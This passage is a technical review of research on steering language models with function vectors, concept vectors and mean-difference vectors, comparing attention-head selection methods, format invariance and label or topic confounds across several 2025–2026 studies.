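The in-context scores for the two style tasks should be read with some caution, partly because they come from a question-and-answer format that made the text badly repetitive. After a complaint about a car rental, one steered model wrote "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" and then blank lines. Given an insulting political sentence, another, Pythia 6.9B, wrote little more than the fragment "However, the law" twice. For their main results, Brumley and colleagues used a plainer format that kept the text more fluent but steered somewhat less strongly. The scoring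 is also lenient. A reply counts as detoxified unless a classifier gives it a probability above 0.9 of being unsafe, so a reply unrelated to the original sentence can pass.

When Brumley and colleagues put the word tasks into ordinary sentences, both kinds of vector became less accurate. Accuracy with function vectors stayed well above the unmodified model's on every task, but in-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and lost nearly all of it on others.

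In-context vectors were also very sensitive to the contrast pairs. For capitalization, the original format pairs an input with its output, and the vector scored 25.9%, slightly below the unmodified model. The score rose to 66.5% when Brumley and colleagues gave both texts in a pair the same question, with the correct answer in one and a random string in the other. Because both texts then have a question and an answer, the difference between them depends more on whether the answer is correct.

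Brumley and colleagues searched over strengths and numbers of examples for each in-context vector, but used one strength and one layer for the function vectors. Because the function vectors got less tuning, their win on word tasks is more convincing and their loss on style tasks is less convincing. Moving the function vector from layer 11 to a middle layer improved average performance on the style tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21.36%. On word tasks, every change of location made performance worse. So function vectors carry some information about style, but layer 11 is a poor place to add them for style tasks. Even if those gains are percentage points, they would close only part of the gaps in the table.

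### Do a few heads explain the split?

Brumley and colleagues suggest that function vectors work when a small number of attention heads have a large total effect. For each task, they added up the mean indirect effects of the top 20 heads and found that this total correlated strongly with the function vector's performance. The total was high for the capital cities task and low for detoxification. They infer that broad behaviors don't depend on only a few heads, and that attention may not be the only mechanism involved.

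This is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. The indirect effect measures how far a head's average output pushes the model toward the right answer, and the function vector is a sum of those same average outputs. So the two would probably be related even if the number of heads didn't matter. The correlation is also based on only six tasks.

A bigger problem is that the example answers in the shuffled detoxification prompts are all still polite. Shuffling destroys the rule in the antonym task, but in detoxification it only gives each toxic sentence the polite version of another sentence. A head that carries "answer politely" would therefore behave much the same way in both runs, and patching it would have little effect. The total could be low because shuffling removed the pairing but kept the style. A better test would use corrupted prompts whose example answers keep the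 toxic wording.

The output score may also measure style poorly. For word tasks, Todd and colleagues score the probability of the first token of the correct answer. That works for a one-word antonym, but a polite sentence can begin in many ways. A head could make the whole reply more polite without raising the probability of the reference answer's first token.

Both vectors may also work less well on tasks that require many skills. Peng and colleagues tested them on questions about images, which can require skills such as counting and recognizing objects. On one set of questions, the model scored 29.25% without examples and 56.18% with 32 examples. It scored 30.21% with the function vector and 34.75% with the in-context vector. On a second set, both vectors improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Peng and colleagues argue that one vector extracted this way can't represent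 such a varied task. Training one vector for each layer to imitate the effect of examples raised the score on the first set to 58.54%.

### Function vectors in 36 models

Results from one chat model can't show whether the advantage on word tasks is general. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. For each model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy without examples to the same model's accuracy with five examples.

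The experiments covered every layer. The default setting kept the strength at 1 and used few heads, while the tuned setting also searched over strengths from 0.5 to 64 and sets of 2 to 1,024 heads. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that recovered at least a given fraction of five-example accuracy. It also includes task vectors, which patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position with the state from a prompt with examples, without selecting heads.

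| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came close to five-example performance in only a fifth of cases, and task vectors did better. Tuning helped a lot, but Da Silva and colleagues report the best result over the whole search, so the tuned figures are optimistic. Even with tuning, almost a quarter of the combinations reached less than half the five-example accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Function vectors usually worked better on models trained further after pretraining than on their base versions.

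Da Silva and colleagues improved results in many models by changing the vector's strength, which seems to conflict with Brumley and colleagues, who got incoherent text when they tried it. The difference may come from the scoring, since Da Silva and colleagues check only the most likely next token, and a strength that ruins the rest of the text can still count as a success. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also suggests that strength matters. In that paper, function vectors worked on Qwen3 models but not on Gemma3 models without examples, possibly because the residual stream in Gemma3 grows so large that the vector needs scaling up.

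Da Silva and colleagues also tested the assumption that a few heads are enough. Small sets of heads worked well for past tenses, capitals and translation into English, but translation from English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capital-city vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of the model's heads. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, capital cities were one of the clearest cases where 20 heads had a strong effect. Whether a few heads are enough for a task therefore depends partly on the model, and tasks that suit function vectors in one model may not suit them in another.

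The selected heads may still be important. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the damage from disabling function-vector heads with the damage from disabling induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. It concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. However, even if heads are necessary for a task, inserting their average outputs into a prompt with no examples may not be enough to reproduce it.

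### A mean difference with the same name

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) also uses the term "function vector", but for an ordinary mean-difference vector. Nadaf averages the residual stream at the last token over prompts with correct examples and subtracts the average over prompts without examples. The method involves no patching or selection of heads.

| Study | What goes into the vector | Where it is added |
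|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Sum of average outputs from selected heads | Last token, one layer |
| Brumley and colleagues, in-context vectors | Summary of differences between paired texts | Every token, every layer |
| Nadaf | Mean with examples minus mean without | Last token, one layer |

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". A vector from each template then steered the model on the other seven, which gives 56 directed pairs per task. These are some of the results for the base Llama model, using the best layer and strength:

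| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Capital city | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Capitalization | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 |

Most vectors worked nearly as well when the template changed. Transfer between templates of different styles, such as a question and a line of code, was about as good as transfer within a style. The best predictor of transfer was how well a vector worked on its own template. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction once the task was known, so a high similarity isn't good evidence that two analyses have found equally useful vectors.

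These results may not contradict the idea that contrastive vectors suit style but not precise word mappings, because every one of Nadaf's templates names the task. For example, Nadaf uses prompts like "The opposite of fast is" both to build the antonym vector and to test it. The subtraction tends to remove task information that appears on both sides of the contrast, so what remains may be largely the effect of having seen examples at all, such as a tendency to give a short answer immediately. Consistent with this, the vectors worked best on tasks that the model could already do without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt for a plural would help to show whether the vector carries the antonym mapping or mainly this general effect of examples.

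Todd and colleagues' test is harder because it gives the model a bare word, which doesn't tell it which task to perform. Function vectors from selected heads can be less stable than Nadaf's results suggest. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, they often weakened when the prompt format changed, while a related kind called concept vectors was more stable.

Results varied widely between models here too. When the task was to name something's category, such as "animal" for a dog, accuracy on the same template was 0.085 in the base Llama model and 0.902 in the base Gemma model. Steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, although results on individual prompts can get worse even when the average improves.

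The title refers to a gap between steering and reading out the answer. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital with 0.880 accuracy, but applying the model's final matrix to its unsteered states put the right city among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time, at any layer. After steering, the figure was still at most 7.8%. Nadaf concludes that the vector acts through information this readout can't detect. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a steered answer counts if the city appears anywhere in five generated tokens, while the readout checks only the next one. At the last layer, the readout is the model's next-token prediction, so a low score there alongside high accuracy would suggest that the city usually appears slightly later in the generated text.

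Nadaf also used activation patching to find the layers where transfer between templates happens. One run used the vector from the correct template, and another used a vector from a different template. Nadaf patched the residual stream between the two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy recovered. For past tense, plural, first letter and antonym, patching some layers gave perfect recovery in four or five of the six models. For spelling words backwards and reversing the sentiment of a phrase, recovery was zero at every layer in five models. Average recovery over all cases and layers was between 0.10 and 0.30.

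Nadaf interprets this as evidence that easy tasks concentrate the transfer at specific layers and that hard tasks have no localized computation to recover. Zero recovery doesn't support the claim about hard tasks, because steering worked poorly on them and left little accuracy to restore. Perfect recovery at a layer doesn't by itself show that the computation happens there, because a residual-stream patch also carries over the results of earlier layers. The best layers for patching and steering also don't always match. In the base Llama model, recovery peaked at layers 12 to 18, while the best layer for steering toward capital cities averaged 6.5.

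## The same relation in different prompt formats

Nadaf's eight templates vary the wording of a prompt, but each one asks an open-ended question in English. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026), Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson test function vectors against larger changes. They chose seven relations between words: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple and fruit), causes and effects (rain and wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats:

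- Open-ended English prompts give five examples, such as "resistant" with the answer "susceptible", and then a new word.
- Open-ended French prompts have the same layout with French words. Some tests use Spanish instead.
- Multiple-choice prompts give three English examples, each with four lettered options, and the model must answer with a letter.

The researchers ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, through Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). If a function vector contained only the relation, it wouldn't matter which format it came from.

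### Ranking heads by effect and by similarity

The first ranking orders heads by their indirect effect on scrambled prompts. Todd and colleagues measured this effect only on open-ended English prompts, but Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson averaged it over all three formats.

The second ranking uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that describes a system by which inputs it treats alike. For each attention head $h$, the researchers record its output $a_h$ at the last token of every prompt and compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. They then correlate these similarities with a table $D$, in which $D_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ show the same relation and 0 if they don't:

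$$\text{score}(h) = \rho_{i<j}\big(\cos(a_h(p_i),\, a_h(p_j)),\; D_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. With two relations, two formats, and one prompt for each combination, a head scores 1 if its outputs are similar only when the relation matches, and −0.5 if they are similar only when the format matches.

With the real prompts, about a third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format. A head that recognizes relations only within a format still gets some credit, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the head ignores format. The score also doesn't use the model's answer, and in that respect it is closer to a probe or a mean difference than to patching.

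A concept vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest similarity scores. The researchers used one to five heads for steering, depending on the model. They built function vectors the same way from the heads with the largest indirect effects, so any difference between the two kinds of vector comes from the choice of heads.

The two rankings have almost nothing in common at the top. This table shows how many heads appear in both lists:

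| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Two random lists of five heads would usually share none either, so the short lists show only that a very high score on one measure doesn't predict a very high score on the other. The lists of 100 do show a connection. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about two, but the real lists share six. In the 8B model, random lists would share about ten, but the real ones share 28. Both scores peak in similar layers, so ranking whole layers could easily hide the difference between the two sets of heads.

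### The same heads with different outputs

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type (open-ended or multiple choice) had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. For a single relation, the open-ended and multiple-choice function vectors were nearly perpendicular. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by question type, with an average similarity of 0.55 among vectors of the same question type.

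The grouping of concept vectors is unsurprising, because the researchers used the same score to select the heads and to compare the vectors. The grouping of function vectors by format is more informative, because the selection method did not favor it.

The function vectors might group by format because a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open-ended answer is a word. But they still grouped by format when the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the option's word. Different heads could also matter in different formats, but three heads in the 70B model ranked in the top ten for every format. Within multiple choice, the outputs of these three heads grouped by relation, but they were nearly perpendicular to the same heads' outputs on open-ended prompts for the same relation.

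*Causality ≠ Invariance* takes this as evidence that the heads have no linear representation of the relation that is the same in every format. That goes too far, because outputs with a low cosine similarity can still share a component. Suppose the outputs for antonyms are (1, 4, 0) on open-ended prompts and (1, 0, 4) on multiple-choice prompts, where the first coordinate represents the relation and the other two represent the format. The cosine similarity is 1/17, or about 0.06, even though the relation coordinate is identical. Subtracting each format's average output over all the relations would remove the format coordinates in this example, and would be a direct way to look for a shared component in the real heads.

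### Steering with a vector from another format

Nadaf found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a vector does, so the steering experiments matter more. Each test prompt starts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, continues with two English-to-French translations, and ends with an English word. Without steering, the model tends to translate that word into French. The researchers added a vector at the last token and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer under the first relation, averaged over 100 prompts for each relation.

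When the vectors came from open-ended English prompts, the same format as the test, function vectors usually produced a larger gain than concept vectors. Function vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts were often much less effective, especially those from multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors more often kept a positive effect.

One antonym prompt ends with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gives a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens that gained the most from steering, in percentage points:

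| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet, so the function vector from French prompts carried both the antonym relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the bracket that opens an answer such as "(d)", in a prompt that offered no options. The concept vector raised "sweet" in all three cases.

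To measure consistency over the whole vocabulary, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from matching and non-matching formats. The two distributions were closer together for concept vectors in all four models. Weaker steering could explain some of this, because a vector that changes little leaves both distributions close to the original. But it can't explain the "salty" example, where every concept vector raised "sweet" by at least 35 points.

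In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, for example "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). It seems that the vectors strengthen the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language of the answer.

Concept vectors are more consistent across formats, but they did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they appear to amplify a relation that is already in the prompt but not to introduce one. They may also exist only for some relations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found no linear representation that stayed the same across formats for more abstract relations such as "previous" and "next".

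Neither concept vectors nor function vectors are mean differences, so no subtraction removes the format information in the chosen heads' outputs. Selecting the heads by patching did not filter it out either, because the scrambled prompts keep the same format and the score increases with whatever helps produce the expected token. These experiments therefore show a limit of choosing heads by their causal effect, but not that a subtraction would work better.

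### A general signal for translation

In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts made French answers more likely across relations. Vectors from Spanish prompts had almost the same effect, even though the test prompts contained no Spanish. So these vectors seem to carry, at least in part, a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found a similar pattern in three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They took function vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish and added them to prompts without examples. The correct translation moved up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten target languages they tested, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. For the word "password", steering raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by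 0.214 in Llama-3.2-3B and slightly raised the probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations.

This measure can overstate the effect, since a token that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement but is still very unlikely. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream gives some further support, because it made the right translations rank lower in several languages but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

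Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads were also shared across the translation directions that Laiyk and colleagues compared. This makes sense because they scrambled the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, which breaks the match between each word and its translation but leaves every answer in the same language. Contrasting prompts this way can find heads that help with translation, but it isn't designed to find heads that determine whether the answer is in French or German.

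### Patching between formats

Patching within one format might favor heads that work only in that format. To check this, *Causality ≠ Invariance* also reports experiments that patch average outputs from correct prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Source format | Target format | Largest average effect of any head | Top-5 heads shared with the original function-vector ranking |
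|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

No top-five concept head appeared in the top five of any of these rankings. When the target was open-ended, patching mostly recovered the original causal heads. When the target was multiple choice, even the best head had almost no effect, so those two rankings are weak evidence about which heads matter.

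Patching a head's multiple-choice output into an open-ended English prompt could raise the right answer's probability by 0.23. This suggests that the two formats share something, even though their summed outputs are so different. A small common part, like the first coordinate in the earlier example, may be enough to convey the relation. Some of the rise could also come from removing the head's misleading output on the scrambled prompt. Either way, the set of important heads carried over between formats better than the vectors did.

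That stability has limits, because all three formats teach the task through examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares function vectors built from examples with ones built from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", for about 50 tasks. The two lists of top 20 heads shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than chance, but most of the heads differ.

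The two rankings also use different baselines, which may explain some of the difference between them. Davidson and colleagues shuffled the answers in the example prompts, but replaced the instructions with unrelated text, random but equally likely token sequences, or instructions for another task. Which of these three replacements they used made little difference to the top heads.

They also built vectors using the list of heads from one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. These vectors were less accurate than those built from a single kind of prompt. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instruction prompts and the outputs from example prompts than when the sources were swapped. So a head can be useful for a task under both kinds of prompt and still rank near the top under only one of them.

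### What happens when the heads are removed

Restoring one head at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, so the model may still use concept heads even though they don't appear in the patching results. In September 2026, Pinier and colleagues tested the opposite intervention, removing many heads, on a different kind of task.

The models receive seven words or symbols arranged in a pattern and must supply the eighth. For example, AAABAAA continues with B. Each prompt gives three solved examples of the same pattern with different words. The study covers 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families.

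Pinier and colleagues ranked function-vector heads by attribution patching on open-ended English prompts. They ranked concept heads by using representational similarity analysis on 1,200 prompts to find heads that group prompts by pattern, whether the prompts use English words, German words or symbols, and whether the questions are open-ended or multiple-choice. They also ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled brain recordings from people doing the same task. They then set head outputs to zero in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

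| Ranking | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Heads that resemble brain recordings | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 function-vector heads, about 2.4% of the total, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The ranking came from open-ended prompts and the accuracy test used multiple-choice ones, so here too the heads remained important in the new format.

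In all 17 models, removing concept heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This qualifies the conclusion in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that concept heads don't appear to drive the model's behavior. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson had suggested that these heads might either detect the relation before other heads act on it or serve as a backup that the model doesn't normally need. The losses are evidence against a pure backup role, because removing a backup shouldn't hurt performance while the main heads still work.

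The evidence isn't conclusive, however. At the point of greatest loss, the experiment removes almost 1,000 heads from a 70B model, and these may include many function-vector heads. The random sets also don't match the concept heads by layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 150 highest-ranked concept heads all lie between layers 22 and 39, and removing any large group of heads from those layers might be unusually harmful.

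In another experiment on the same model, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated symbols. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier that read the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern on every trial. Finding a representation that is stable across formats therefore does not show that the model can use it to answer correctly.

### Changing the language and the meaning separately

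Patching can separate a relation from the form of the answer if the contrast changes only one of them at a time. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, did this for the translation of whole sentences between English and ten other languages. Their correct prompts give five translated sentences with no instruction, and they corrupt these prompts in two ways:

1. To find heads that identify the target language, they keep the meaning of each example translation but put it into some other language.
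2. To find heads that match meaning, they keep the target language but replace each example translation with an unrelated sentence.

A full sentence has many tokens, so they also had to choose where to patch. They compared the model's predictions after the correct and corrupted examples at each position in the reference translation, and patched at the position where the predictions differed most.

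Fewer than 1% of heads had a markedly larger effect than the rest, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The top-ranked heads mostly differed between the two corruptions. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads in each ranking had about 23% in common (a Jaccard index of 0.13).

Steering and removal experiments support this division. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a sentence with no examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of roughly 1% of the heads from each group at every token it generated. The model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Removing the language heads left the model unable to write in the correct target language. The vectors for meaning also worked for other translation directions with little loss of quality.

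## Label and topic confounds in mean-difference vectors

Lasnier and colleagues separated language from meaning by writing prompts in which only one of them changed. Many mean-difference contrasts lack that control, and two studies from the second half of 2026 measured the resulting confounds. The unwanted difference was the model's own answer in one study and the topic of the examples in the other.

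### A reasoning vector that carried the answer

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave 18 models short logic problems. Each model reads a premise and a hypothesis, reasons step by step, and labels the hypothesis an entailment if it follows from the premise or a contradiction if it can't be true. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

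Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model studied most closely, answered "entailment" almost every time. On 16,384 problems, it got 99.7% of the 11,427 entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. One of the two contradiction rules is debatable, since Alice can be next to Bob and Bob next to Charlie while Alice is also next to Charlie. But the model also got every problem under the clear-cut rule wrong.

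Yuan and Vlachos built a mean-difference vector at layer 13 of 16 by averaging the activations on 100 contradiction problems that the model got right and subtracting the average on 100 that it got wrong. Although both pools contain only contradiction problems, every right answer ends in "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment", so the contrast between right and wrong answers is also a contrast between the two labels.

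A simple model shows what the subtraction keeps. Suppose each activation is a sum

$$h = b + s\,r + y\,u$$

where $b$ is common to all problems, $r$ is whatever accompanies correct reasoning, and $u$ is a direction for the output label. The number $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $y$ is 1 if the model outputs "contradiction" and −1 if it outputs "entailment". On contradiction problems, the right answers average $b + r + u$ and the wrong ones $b - u$, so the vector is $r + 2u$. If $r$ is small in the late layers, the vector is mostly a label direction.

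The pools may also differ in prompt format, a further confound, because the right answers came from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. When discussing one of their controls, Yuan and Vlachos describe the pools differently, as entailment problems against contradiction problems. With those pools, nearly every output on both sides would be "entailment", and the vector would reflect the type of problem instead.

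Close to the output, pushing along a label direction is almost the same as editing the logits. If no layers came after the steered one, adding the vector at strength $\alpha$ would change the gap between the two labels by

$$\alpha\,\hat{v}\cdot(w_{\text{contradiction}} - w_{\text{entailment}})$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the vector scaled to length 1 and each $w$ is the final matrix's vector for that label. This amount is the same for every prompt. Three layers do follow layer 13, so the formula is only approximate here, and Yuan and Vlachos did not measure how closely their vector aligns with the difference between the two $w$ vectors. It would be worth knowing. Billa found that steering succeeds when the vector, read through the final matrix, gives the target token a high weight. A researcher who picks layers by that measure may be picking the ones where a label override works best.

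### Testing the vector on rules the model already handles

When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on the two failing rules, accuracy there rose to 100%. That requires no reasoning at all, because "contradiction" is the right answer to every one of those problems. Their test, cross-rule transfer, therefore moves the vector to rules where it isn't:

1. Find rules in the same domain, with the same answer labels, on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
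2. Add the vector to every problem from those rules.
3. Count the right answers that become wrong, and note which label replaces them.
4. If accuracy stays above the threshold, call the vector a reasoning repair. If accuracy collapses and most errors are the target label, call it a label override.

On 500 entailment problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. The result was similar on a subset of MNLI, a benchmark of more natural sentences, where a vector built from MNLI failures cut accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%. A standard check for side effects on unrelated questions, such as trivia, would probably have missed this, because neither label is a possible answer to those questions.

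The test is more reliable for identifying bad vectors than good ones. A vector too weak to change any answers would keep accuracy high on these rules, so passing is weak evidence unless the same vector, at the same strength, also corrects answers on the failing rules. Even then, the vector might have shifted a threshold without improving the reasoning.

Several controls support the diagnosis, and the most convincing one varies where the vector is added. Adding it only at the final label recovered every contradiction, while adding it only as the model wrote out its reasoning recovered none. If the vector worked by repairing the reasoning, adding it during the reasoning should have helped.

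Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a plain logit bias, which adds a constant of 3 to one label's score. On three other reasoning benchmarks, both methods gave accuracies of 50%, 29% and 46%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that forces the same answer would score the same. Steering changed Llama's answers on these benchmarks from all "entailment" to all "contradiction", which is why accuracy on one of them fell from 71% to 29%.

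Accuracy on the entailment rules still fell to 44.2% when the first principal component of the activations replaced the mean difference. The problem comes from the contrast, so summarizing the same activations another way doesn't remove it.

The paper is inconsistent about steering strength. Its text states that no strength restores the contradictions without destroying the entailments, but its table of strengths shows 100% accuracy on the original problems at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with a fall to 68.3% only at 1.5, the strength used in the test. The table's unsteered accuracy, 69.6%, matches that of the full mixed set. If the other rows also cover the full set, weaker steering made every answer correct. A constant bias can do that only if the unsteered model already favored "entailment" less strongly on the contradictions than on the true entailments. The vector would still be a label direction,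 but the model would already have had the information to distinguish the two classes and lacked only the right threshold.

Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct's accuracy on entailment problems instead rose from 45.2% to 74.2%, as false contradictions dropped from 270 to 129. This is not a successful transfer, because Qwen started far below the 95% that the test requires, as Yuan and Vlachos point out, and its vector pointed toward "entailment", the right answer to every problem in the set. The same vector lowered Qwen's accuracy on ProntoQA, one of the three other benchmarks, from 78% to 22%.

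The result for a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, is harder to explain. Before steering, it mostly failed to give a readable answer. Steering raised its score on the CLUTRR benchmark from 0% to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the expected format and a label that happened to be right. But a single forced label can't account for a score of 100%, because Llama scored 50% on CLUTRR when it gave the same label every time, whichever label that was. Part of the improvement clearly came from the format, but the readable answers also seem to have depended on the question.

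### How AxBench builds its contrasts

A mean-difference vector can capture topic, genre and writing style in the same way it captures a label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, shows how easily this happens. It tests methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a method gets 72 positive and 72 negative examples, each an instruction with a response.

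| | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Deliberately included | Not requested |
| Type of instruction | The genre that suits the concept | 70% text, 15% code, 15% math |
| Author of the response | GPT-4o-mini | The model to be steered |

AxBench uses the same negatives for every concept, which saves money and tests whether a method generalizes. But for a programming concept, the mean difference will also contain the difference between code and ordinary prose, and for any concept it may contain the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and the steered model's. AxBench includes hard negatives, which use a word from the concept in another sense, but only for evaluation. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also uses shared negatives, computing the mean difference from 48 examples of the concept and 64 shared negatives.

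A mean difference built this way detects concepts very well but steers poorly. It had the highest average detection score of any method (0.942, where chance is 0.5). To score steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalizes a low rating on any of them. The mean difference averaged 0.239, compared with 0.894 for a prompt asking for the concept. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. A high detection score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a vector isolates the concept. The low steering score could have causes other than confounds, such as the choice of layer.

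In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a mean-difference vector by subtracting average activations on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, from those on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. When they used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B on 128 ordinary instructions, the responses brought in immune signaling, mouse models, disease and a general habit of citing studies, depending on the instruction. Whether the habit of citing studies is a confound depends on the vector's purpose. Someone who wants medical vocabulary would probably not want every answer framed as a research finding.

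### Planting a topic on purpose

In real data, researchers rarely know how much of a vector comes from a confound. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) therefore added a topic confound deliberately in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Using ten AxBench concepts, they grouped the instructions into five topics by their activations. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from one topic.

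They measured each concept's vector from the grand mean, which is the average of all the class means:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average activation for the target concept, and $\delta_t$ is $\mu_t$ minus the grand mean. Suppose a topic accounts for a share $p$ of the target's examples and a share $q$ of the examples behind the grand mean. Then $\delta_t$ contains roughly $(p - q)$ times the difference in mean activation between examples on that topic and examples off it. With shares of 0.9 and 0.2, $\delta_t$ contains 0.7 of the topic difference, which will dominate if it is larger than the concept difference. If the topic had the same share in every class, it would cancel in the subtraction.

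With the skewed data, the vector pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.849), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

Xenos and colleagues correct for this without being told the topics. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, assumes that a nuisance such as topic also varies within and between the other classes, while the target concept mostly doesn't. For each class $c$, it computes a scatter matrix, which records how far the activations lie from the grand mean in every direction:

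$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^{\top}$$

The covariance $\Sigma_c$ is the spread within the class, and the other term is the distance of the class average from the grand mean. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from the target's:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c$$

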